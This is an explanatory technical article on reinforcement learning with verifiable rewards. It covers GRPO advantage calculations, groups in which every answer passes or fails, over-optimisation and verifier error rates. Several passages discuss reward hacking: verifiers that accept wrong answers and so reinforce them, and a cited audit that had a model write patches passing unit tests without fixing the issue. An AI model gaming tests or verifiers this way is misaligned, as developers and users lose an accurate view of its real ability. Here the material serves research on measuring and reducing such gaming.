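# Do pass rates stay informative during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards?

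## How a verifier's verdicts become a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics, where the program compares the final answer with a known solution, and for code, where it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant. The method spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to build the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). By December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had called RLVR the de facto new major stage of training, in a year-end review that Willison (2025) quotes.

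The pass rate is the share of attempts that the program accepts. Training pushes it up, and developers also use it to judge whether the model is improving. Whether it can work as both a training target and a measure of progress over thousands of steps depends on what happens in each step.

### One training step

Take the problem "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", whose answer is 24. The model in training writes eight complete solutions, called rollouts, which together form a group. The model is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. The rollouts differ because sampling is random. Suppose two end in 24 and six end in some other number. The checking program, or verifier, extracts the final number from each rollout and returns a reward of 1 if it is 24 and 0 otherwise. The pass rate for this problem at this step is 2 out of 8, or 25%.

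A raw reward needs a yardstick, since a 1 means little on a problem that the policy always solves and a good deal on one that it nearly always fails. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) gets its yardstick from a second neural network, trained alongside the policy to predict how much reward to expect. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers dropped the second network and used the group's own average instead. They named the result Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It gives each rollout an advantage:

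A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group and std is their rewards' standard deviation. In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each accepted rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. If seven of the eight rollouts had passed, each accepted rollout would have gotten +0.38 and the rejected one −2.65. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every advantage would have been zero. Some variants scale the advantages differently. Dr. GRPO, for example, leaves out the standard deviation, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. This would change the original example's advantages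 to +0.75 and −0.25.

GRPO calculates an answer's advantage only by comparing it with other answers to the same problem, so runs tend to sample many answers per problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this practice differs from earlier methods, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one batch of rollouts can move a token's probability. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, discourages larger changes. The next step repeats the process with new problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning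 alone, each step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Over that run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The formula uses only the group's rewards. If one of the two accepted rollouts had been wrong, its advantage would still have been +1.73, and the update would have reinforced it as strongly as the correct one. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives (wrong answers that pass). The advantage also applies to the whole rollout, so a mistaken step on the way to an accepted answer gains probability along with the rest.

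### Why developers turned to verifiable rewards

Before RLVR, the reward usually came from a reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Such a model can score any text, but it only approximates human judgement, and heavy optimisation exposes its errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, optimised policies against the proxies alone, and then scored those policies with both. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed the curve

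R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so a smaller β means a later peak. Larger proxies did better, but a KL penalty brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given distance from the start; it acted much like stopping early.

This is over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where more proxy reward strictly means less true reward. In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised model improves by that measure even on new examples, but those improvements no longer bring it closer to the goal. Testing on new problems marked by the same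 verifier can therefore expose overfitting but miss over-optimisation completely.

Optimising a proxy can lower the true reward even when the proxy is not a neural reward model. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random and optimised the proxy with increasing force, producing 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then dropped. In their geometric explanation, once optimisation reaches the limits of what any policy can do in that world, the direction that most improves the proxy may no longer improve the true reward. The 19.3% figure does not carry over to language models, since the worlds were tiny and the rewards random. But the proxies,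 like an answer checker, were fixed functions with no learned parameters.

DeepSeek avoided reward models on reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models in response would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. For tasks that no rule could check, they limited the use of learned rewards. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, they used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to exploitation. Rule-based rewards seemed to avoid this problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, the field widely assumed that they were difficult to game, and the PRIME paper described exact answer matching as unhackable.

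Evidence supported some of that optimism. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, verifiable rewards alone worked better than verifiable rewards combined with a reward model's scores. But the same experiments also produced over-optimisation. As the researchers weakened the KL penalty and the policy drifted further from its starting point, average benchmark scores typically fell. A verifier is also a program that someone wrote, and it has its own error rates.

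### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exams, where marks track knowledge well enough until students have a strong reason to raise their marks by other means, such as cheating.

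Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a definition. Write J_true(π) for the true reward that a policy π earns on average and J_proxy(π) for its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic (1) above cleaning the other two rooms (0), though the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always or never cleans a given room. If the robot can act at random, that proxy fails too, because cleaning the attic half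 the time scores higher on the proxy than always cleaning the kitchen (0.5 against 0) but lower on the true reward (0.5 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. A companion theorem, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates in corrected form, guarantees more useful unhackable proxies, but only for finite sets of policies. The first theorem fits language models better, because their policies are stochastic and training shifts their probabilities continuously. But unhackability is a very demanding standard. A proxy is hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and training may never make that change.

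In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) apply the definition to verifiers. The proxy is the pass rate, and the true reward is true accuracy, the share of rollouts that are correct by the intended standard. Suppose an early policy passes on 50% of its rollouts, all of them correct. A later policy passes on 80%, made up of 20% of all rollouts that are correct and 60% that are errors the verifier accepts. The pass rate has risen by 30 points, while true accuracy has fallen by 30. The later policy still scores higher on the RLVR objective, which contains only the total probability of acceptance.

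Reward hacking is a rise in the trained reward accompanied by a fall in true performance. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, counting a policy as hacking only when its true reward drops below that of the policy it started from. If a run's true accuracy goes from 40% to 70% and back to 55% while its pass rate keeps rising, the narrower definition does not count it as hacking. The wider definition is worth keeping because anyone deciding when to stop the run would want to know about the lost 15 points.

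### From an accepted answer to general ability

"True performance" can mean several things, and the verifier's verdict is more direct evidence of some than of others. Developers mostly want general ability. Sound reasoning on the training problems is evidence of that ability, a correct final answer is evidence of sound reasoning, and acceptance by the verifier is evidence of a correct answer. Any of these inferences can fail, and the divisor problem is enough to make the first few fail.

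For grade-school word problems, the *Tulu 3* verifier extracts the last number the model produces and compares it with the reference answer. If the reference is 24, a rollout that ends "so there are 23, or perhaps 24" would pass such a check without settling on an answer. A rollout that ends "twenty-four" would fail if the program looks only for digits.

A rollout might instead list the divisors one by one, leave out 40, count 36 twice and still arrive at the correct answer, 24. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the term spurious reasoning for cases like this, including those where the model guesses the answer first and then writes a justification. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer with flawed steps counts as a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer only wants right answers.

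Papers disagree about how much harm comes from rollouts that reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) found that they persist throughout training. Early on they are useful as shortcuts to correct answers, while the policy cannot yet produce fully correct solutions, but later they may hold learning back. The analysis in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) implies that rewarding answers alone will favour good reasoning in the ideal case, where sound reasoning nearly always reaches the right answer and unsound reasoning nearly never does. The paper also acknowledges that a pretrained model's biases can produce right answers by coincidence. The harm therefore depends on how often bad reasoning reaches the right answer by chance, which surely varies with the problem. A wrong method will seldom produce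 a particular four-digit number, but it will answer a yes-or-no question correctly about half the time. Difficulty also matters. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used another language model to grade the reasoning behind correct answers, and found that its quality was lower on problems the policy had rarely solved at the outset and stayed low on the problems that resisted training.

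Results for the smaller *Tulu 3* model illustrate the last link, from the training tasks to general ability. RLVR raised its score on GSM8K, the grade-school math word problems that the training targeted, from 84.3 to 87.6. Its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8, while its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.7 to 68.2.

### Contrast and validity

A pass rate can stop being informative in two ways. It can lose contrast, meaning that the groups no longer contain both passing and failing rollouts, so the advantages are all zero. It can also lose validity if passing no longer shows the ability that training is meant to build.

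The pass rate's accuracy and the contrast between passes and failures can each fail without the other. A policy that has mastered counting divisors passes every time, and its pass rate of 100% is accurate, but further training on those problems teaches it nothing. A policy that passes half the time by ending on a hedge has plenty of contrast, but every update strengthens the hedging. The pass rate would flatten for the first policy and climb for the second, so the worse policy would look healthier on a chart.

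Contrast and validity can also fail together. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a test bed in which the researchers could compute exact rewards for both outcomes and the explanations behind them. A verifier that checked only outcomes did no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, with an error rate of 0.504. Its rewards also saturated within a few steps, which left training with almost no signal. Adding harder problems would restore contrast by making some rollouts fail again, but it may also reduce validity, because *The Unlearnability Phenomenon* found the weakest reasoning behind right answers on hard problems.

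## When all answers to a problem pass or all fail

Even if the verifier never makes a mistake, so that the pass rate equals true accuracy, training can run out of problems that produce both passes and failures. As the policy improves, problems that used to produce a mix start to produce only passes, and some problems are so hard that every rollout fails from the beginning. In both cases, the advantages for the group of rollouts are all zero. The policy's pass rate on a problem and the group size largely determine how often this happens and how much the policy learns from the remaining groups.

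### How much one group moves the policy

Say that k of the G rollouts pass, and that k is neither 0 nor G. The average reward is k/G, and the standard deviation of the rewards is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

GRPO therefore gives each passing rollout an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ) and each failing one an advantage of −k/(Gσ). Write s_i for the gradient of rollout i's log-probability, which is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make that rollout more likely. Let s₊ be the average of these directions over the passing rollouts and s₋ the average over the failing ones. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the group contributes the following to the first update after sampling:

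g = (1/G) Σ A_i s_i = [k(G − k) / (G²σ)] (s₊ − s₋)

Since k(G − k)/G² is just σ², this simplifies to

g = σ (s₊ − s₋)

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The difference in brackets points away from the failing rollouts and towards the passing ones, and σ sets how far the policy moves in that direction. In the divisor example, where two of eight rollouts passed, σ is 0.433. It would be 0.5 for an even split and 0.331 for seven passes out of eight. If all eight pass or all eight fail, σ is zero and the rewards don't change the policy, although a KL penalty still could.

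σ is the length of the update, as Bay and Yearick describe it, only when the difference in brackets has length one. This holds in the one-parameter model they use for most of their calculations. In a language model, the length of that difference depends on how different the passing and failing rollouts are, so two groups with the same σ can move the policy by different amounts.

Three popular algorithms handle σ differently:

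| Algorithm | What it does with σ | Contribution of a mixed group | Silent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides each advantage by it | σ (s₊ − s₋) | Stay in the batch and contribute nothing |
| Dr. GRPO | Leaves out the division | σ² (s₊ − s₋) | Stay in the batch and contribute nothing |
| DAPO | Divides by it, but discards groups where it is zero | σ (s₊ − s₋) | Make way for new groups |

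*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified a bias in GRPO and introduced Dr. GRPO to remove it. GRPO weights a group of answers in proportion to σ, the standard deviation of its rewards, while Dr. GRPO weights it in proportion to σ², which reduces the weight of lopsided groups relative to balanced ones. An even split counts about 1.5 times as much as one pass in eight under GRPO, and about 2.3 times as much under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to very easy and very hard problems than Dr. GRPO does.

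Whether Dr. GRPO is free of difficulty bias depends on what is being weighted. *DisCO* (2025) objects that it still weights each problem by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's pass rate on that problem, while Bay and Yearick say that its weighting is flat. Both are correct, because the gradient of p is itself p(1 − p) times the expected difference between passing and failing directions. A method with that weight therefore follows the gradient of the average pass rate, where a percentage point gained counts equally on every problem. With large groups, GRPO instead follows the gradient of the average of 2 arcsin √p, where a point gained at a pass rate of 5% or 95% counts about 2.3 times as much as a point gained at 50%.

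Whether and how to divide by the standard deviation may not matter much in practice. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation, with no division, and with a single standard deviation for the whole batch. All three performed similarly.

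### How often a group is silent

If each rollout passes with probability p, independently of the others, then all G pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a silent group is the sum:

P(silent) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate on the problem | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | less than 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 90% (or 10%) | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
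| 99% (or 1%) | 92% | 85% | 53% |

With eight rollouts per problem, the share of groups that contain both passing and failing answers falls from 57% to 8% as the pass rate rises from 90% to 99%. A chart of pass rates shows this change only as a modest gain.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* that rollouts on the same question tend to fail in similar ways, which would make a first success rarer than such formulas suggest. But if the policy stays fixed during sampling, p should already be low because of that tendency. Bay and Yearick also checked the formula by drawing groups of eight from logged rollouts. The rollouts all passed or all failed in 43% of the groups, compared with the 44% the formula predicted.

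Hard problems need many more rollouts. A policy that passes 1% of the time needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of even one success. Bay and Yearick ask how large a group must be for its average update to reach a given fraction of what an infinitely large group would provide. If ε is the shortfall one is willing to accept, the answer is approximately

G ≈ 1 / (8ε p(1 − p))

The approximation is too low for very easy and very hard problems, so they also calculated exact values. To get within 5% of the full update, a problem with a 50% pass rate needs 11 rollouts, one with a 10% pass rate needs 36, and one with a 5% pass rate needs 69. With only eight rollouts, the problem with a 5% pass rate gets about half of its full update.

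Large groups may not suit every run, because rollouts used on one problem are not available for others. When Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 with the total number of rollouts fixed, their training curves barely changed.

### Silent groups in real and simulated training

Big-Math is a collection of competition and textbook problems, and 215,608 of them come with Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate over 64 attempts. From these rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that all answers would pass or all would fail in 44% of groups of 8 answers, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, and they concluded that this 11.2% would still produce only all-pass or all-fail groups at any group size. That is a slight overstatement, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a better than even chance of failing 64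 times in a row. Some of the problems it never solved would therefore yield a success with enough attempts.

These figures describe one fixed model before any training on the problems. To see what happens during training, Bay and Yearick simulated a run on 6,000 problems whose initial pass rates followed the Big-Math distribution. Over 150 steps with groups of eight, the silent share rose towards 100% as the simulated policies learned to solve their problems, and the formula predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.999). GRPO brought the hardest quarter of the problems to an average pass rate of 99%, and Dr. GRPO brought them to 88%. But each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so learning to solve one could not affect another, which made the simulation a weak test of the formula.

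Evidence from language models supports this, at least for groups that all pass. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training run in which the share of problems with every rollout correct kept growing. In early GRPO runs, the researchers also saw answers become less random, and nearly identical in some groups. This would also reduce contrast, because a policy that always gives the same answer to a problem either always passes or always fails.

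Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with GRPO and compared the advantages of its rollouts at step 0 and step 240. By step 240, most advantages had shrunk towards zero, but a few were large and negative. Both changes follow from the advantage formula. When 15 of 16 rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of only +0.26, while the one failure gets −3.87. Late in training, much of what the policy can still learn about easy problems therefore comes from its rare mistakes.

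Groups in which every answer fails are a different problem, because they can persist without any progress. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of problems produced no correct rollout in GRPO runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In a comparison of two versions of GRPO across training checkpoints, a higher share of such problems went with lower relative test scores (a correlation of −0.86). This does not prove that the failed groups caused the lower scores, since a weaker policy would both fail more groups and do worse on tests.

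A group of answers that all pass or all fail also gives little information about progress. A policy that has mastered the problem would be expected to pass eight times out of eight, but a policy with a 90% pass rate does so 43% of the time. Nor do eight passes suggest mastery if the verifier is flawed, since it could have accepted eight wrong answers.

### Replacing silent groups

The most direct remedy is to discard groups whose answers all pass or all fail, and sample more problems until the batch is full. *DAPO* calls this dynamic sampling. The paper trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Four other changes, to the clipping rule, the treatment of overlong answers and the averaging of the loss, raised accuracy to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%. Because the changes were added one after another,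 the last eight points measure the effect of dynamic sampling combined with the other four, and it might have added more or less alone.

If 44% of groups are all-pass or all-fail, the system must generate about 1.8 groups for every one it keeps, and if 90% are, it must generate ten. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling can add little time, because a few very long answers usually determine how long a batch takes. Its run with dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner than the run without it.

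In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling with groups of eight answers raised the objective that training optimises but did not improve accuracy on the task. The paper suggests that this filter can remove a problem's correct answers and leave only inferior ones. That explanation may not apply to the original DAPO method, whose published rule keeps or drops whole groups.

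When a group is discarded because its answers all pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a fixed group size causes DAPO to discard hard problems repeatedly, which biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. Zhang and colleagues instead try eight rollouts first, then generate more for the problems where all eight failed, stopping at the first success. For groups that still have only passes or only failures, they replace the measured pass rate with (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of passes among n rollouts, so that the advantages are no longer exactly zero. The whole method used about 48% less computing power than GRPO and matched or improved its test results. But the adjusted pass rate only makes all the answers in such a group more likely or all of them less likely, without indicating which are better.

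Khatri and colleagues tested two filters that need less computing power. One drops groups whose answers all pass or all fail, without replacing them, and the other permanently removes any problem once its pass rate has reached 90%. Each raised the performance level at which training flattened out. But when they later removed individual components from their finished recipe, most removals slowed training without changing the final level much, so the filters may mainly save computing power.

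### Steering problems towards a 50% pass rate

Another approach changes a problem's difficulty by replaying the beginnings of earlier rollouts. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample eight rollouts per problem. If only one or two pass, the policy continues from the opening part of a successful rollout, which makes the problem easier. If six or seven pass, it continues from the opening part of a failed rollout, which makes the problem harder. Training applies only to the newly written continuation. For software tasks, the system also re-executes the replayed actions so that the files and tools are in the right state when the policy takes over.

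Zhu and colleagues give four reasons to aim for a pass rate of 50%. At that rate, the verdict is most uncertain, a group's rollouts are least likely to all pass or all fail, the squared advantages are largest, and the group contains the most pairs of one pass and one failure. With eight rollouts, an even split has 16 such pairs and a group with a single pass has seven. But all four quantities measure how evenly the verdicts divide, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence.

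The experiments compared the new method with a baseline on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest. Both methods already discarded groups in which all answers passed or all failed.

| Model | Test | Baseline | Prefix replay | Time saved in reaching the baseline's best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | SWE-bench Verified | 24.7% | 29.5% | 2.01 times faster |
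| Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 36.8% | 42.2% | 1.55 times faster |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 59.0% | 66.2% | 1.68 times faster |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 57.1% | 67.9% | 1.23 times faster |

The scores come from the training step at which prefix replay did best, which somewhat favors the method. The 14B baseline later reached 27.4%, only 2.1 points below the best result with replay. Each score also averages eight evaluations of a single training run, so it does not show how much results would vary between training runs. The gains in speed are probably more reliable than the gains in score.

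In the 4B run, replay made groups with both passes and failures more common. All rollouts passed or all failed in 51.3% of the baseline's ordinary groups, compared with 26.8% of the groups that started from a replayed opening. Replay cannot help when all eight rollouts fail, because there is no successful opening to replay.

### Why difficulty labels go stale

Developers often measure a model's pass rate on each problem before training and keep only the problems of suitable difficulty. Zhu and colleagues did this for their mathematics runs, removing problems that the 4B model already solved at least 75% of the time. But these pass rates describe the model as it was before training. It may soon always solve a problem that it first solved half the time, and a problem that seemed too hard may become the most useful one in the set.

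Adjusting difficulty in advance has the same weakness. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) gives the policy the first part of a reference solution, which can help even on problems the policy has never solved. If the length of this hint stays fixed, the pass rate drifts towards 100% as the policy improves, and the group again provides no training signal. Beliaev's method adjusts the length during training to keep the average pass rate near 50%, and withdraws the hints before the end. With the same training compute, excluding an initial calibration, it reached 2.1 times GRPO's accuracy on held-out problems for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

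Updating the labels during training introduces noise. A policy with a true pass rate of 50% will pass at most two or at least six of eight rollouts about 29% of the time. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks each problem with a moving average over past visits. This smooths out chance variation, but the estimate lags behind a policy that is improving quickly.

### Why maximum contrast need not mean maximum learning

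An average pass rate of 50% can be misleading. Beliaev notes that it might come from a batch in which half the problems always pass and half always fail, so that no group provides a learning signal. Even when each problem has a pass rate near 50%, the policy may not be learning as much as it could. Beliaev says the arguments for 50% are not a proof, and that noisy rewards or problems with many valid solutions can shift the best pass rate. Zhu and colleagues likewise call 50% a target for the reward signal and "not a global curriculum optimum".

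In their own experiments, a version of prefix replay that always replayed half of the earlier rollout kept 85.1 mixed groups per step, compared with 80.2 for the version that adjusted the length. Yet it reached its best training score later, at step 131 instead of step 110. Its groups were less balanced, with average pass rates of 36% on the hardest replayed problems and 65% on the easiest. The number of mixed groups was therefore a poor guide to learning speed here, although the comparison is still consistent with 50% being a good target.

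In the identity g = σ(s₊ − s₋), an even split between passing and failing rollouts makes σ as large as possible, but the difference s₊ − s₋ could still be unhelpful, for example if the passes were lucky guesses. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) note in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a single correct rollout among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87 whether the policy reasoned its way to the answer or guessed. They classify 55.95% of a widely used set of about 7,500 mathematics problems as having answers from a limited range. Many of these answers are whole numbers between −100 and 100, where they estimate that a random guess is right only 0.5% of the time. Guesses are much more likely to be right on multiple-choice questions.

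### The curves that long runs follow

Silent groups affect what the policy can learn from its training problems. To find out whether it is still improving, developers also measure its pass rate on held-out problems that it never trains on. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 mathematics problems and sampled 16 answers to each after every 100 training steps. They found that the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

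R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R_0 is the starting pass rate and R_C is the pass rate after training with computing power C. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computing power at which the pass rate has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. They combined the best choices from their experiments into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was 61%, and three repeated runs suggested a margin of about 2 points either way.

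The ceiling A depends on the training recipe, so it is not the limit of what the model can learn. In one experiment, calculating the last layer's outputs with higher numerical precision raised A from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers and using larger batches also raised it. A flattening curve therefore shows that one recipe is running out of improvements on one kind of problem, but we can't tell from the fit whether lost contrast, numerical errors or something else is responsible.

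Even held-out problems may be too similar to the training set. On separate benchmarks, runs with small batches stagnated early, while their pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems kept improving. Those problems came from the same collection as the training data, so the fitted curve would not have shown this stagnation.

### When training and held-out pass rates part

Held-out accuracy can also keep rising after the training pass rate levels off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, each on a single mathematics problem. In one run, accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score the model reached after training on 1,209 problems. In that run, the pass rate on the training problem came close to 100% before step 100,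 but the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. In another run, on a simple algebra problem, the training pass rate levelled off just as early, and the average benchmark score rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540.

The policy may have kept learning from a problem it had practically solved partly because its pass rate was only close to 100%, so it still failed occasionally. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, with a group of eight rollouts for each copy. If the policy passed 99% of the time, about ten of the 128 groups would still contain a failure, and GRPO gives rare failures large negative advantages. Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this explanation, since they traced most of the improvement to the part of the training objective that uses the rewards. All but two of the problems they tried also worked as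 the single example, and the model rarely earned any reward on those two.

But the training objective also included a bonus for more varied output, and this bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. Some of the improvement, both with one example and with the larger set, came from the model learning to format its answers as expected. The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics the model learned from one problem.

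Late in both runs, the model's solutions to its training problem became long, unintelligible multilingual text with the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate. Someone who saw only the training rollouts would have thought the model was breaking down. When the model trained on all 1,209 problems, the training results instead suggested more progress than the test scores did. The training pass rate had still not levelled off after 2,000 steps, but test scores had hardly improved since step 1,000.

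An experiment by Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) suggests that part of the rise in training pass rate may contribute little to performance on new problems. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, they compared ordinary GRPO with a version that was modified every ten steps. The modification replaced the total change in each weight matrix since the start of training with its strongest single pattern (its rank-1 component), scaled up to match the size of the full change. They ran the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and with Llama-3.1-8B on the GSM8K word problems.

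Ordinary GRPO earned clearly higher rewards during training, but its test accuracy was only slightly better. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting, because the additional weight changes raised the training reward without a matching gain in test accuracy. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, test accuracy did not fall, so a developer watching only the test score would see nothing wrong. The experiment does not establish that the model memorised its training problems, because interrupting training every ten steps might lower the training reward for other reasons.

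The discarded changes also had some use. When Ye and colleagues applied the same simplification once to models that had already finished training, most got worse at following instructions and at tests of knowledge and safety. One version of Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 77.4% to 73.2% on a safety benchmark. The comparison of training rewards covered only two models, both with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the gap might be different in larger ones.

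## How often verifiers err, and what random errors do

Training would produce silent groups even with a perfect verifier. Real verifiers also err in both directions. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that fail. If the errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an answer is correct, these two rates determine how far the pass rate differs from true accuracy and how much of the training signal remains.

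### Measured error rates

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference rarely accept wrong answers in mathematics, but they often reject correct ones, because there are many ways to write the same number. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a text comparison that rejects 1/e² − 1/6 when the reference is (6 − e²)/(6e²). Gupta and Joshi cite tests by Huang and colleagues in which at least 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but the programs accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct ones.

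Verifier error rates depend heavily on configuration. In an audit by Xin, which the same survey covers, four configurations of popular mathematics verifiers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

Unit tests tend to err the other way, accepting wrong programs, because they run a program on only a few inputs. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and applied them to previously accepted patches from the top 30 coding agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of these patches, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests are always right, about a fifth of the accepted patches were wrong. The false-positive rate is instead the share of wrong patches that the original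 tests accepted. For the leading agent, 37.8% of patches were wrong and the original tests accepted 16.6 of those 37.8 points, which gives a false-positive rate of about 44%.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many tasks have tests that a wrong patch can pass. A language model was given the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and tried to write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch then behaved differently from the reference fix on other inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4, 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%, or 32.0% when the model could not see the reference fix. On R2E-Gym, a set of coding tasks built for training, between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks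 were hackable. But a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix may still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions lowers the SWE-bench Verified rate from 22.4% to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and from 57.8% to 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

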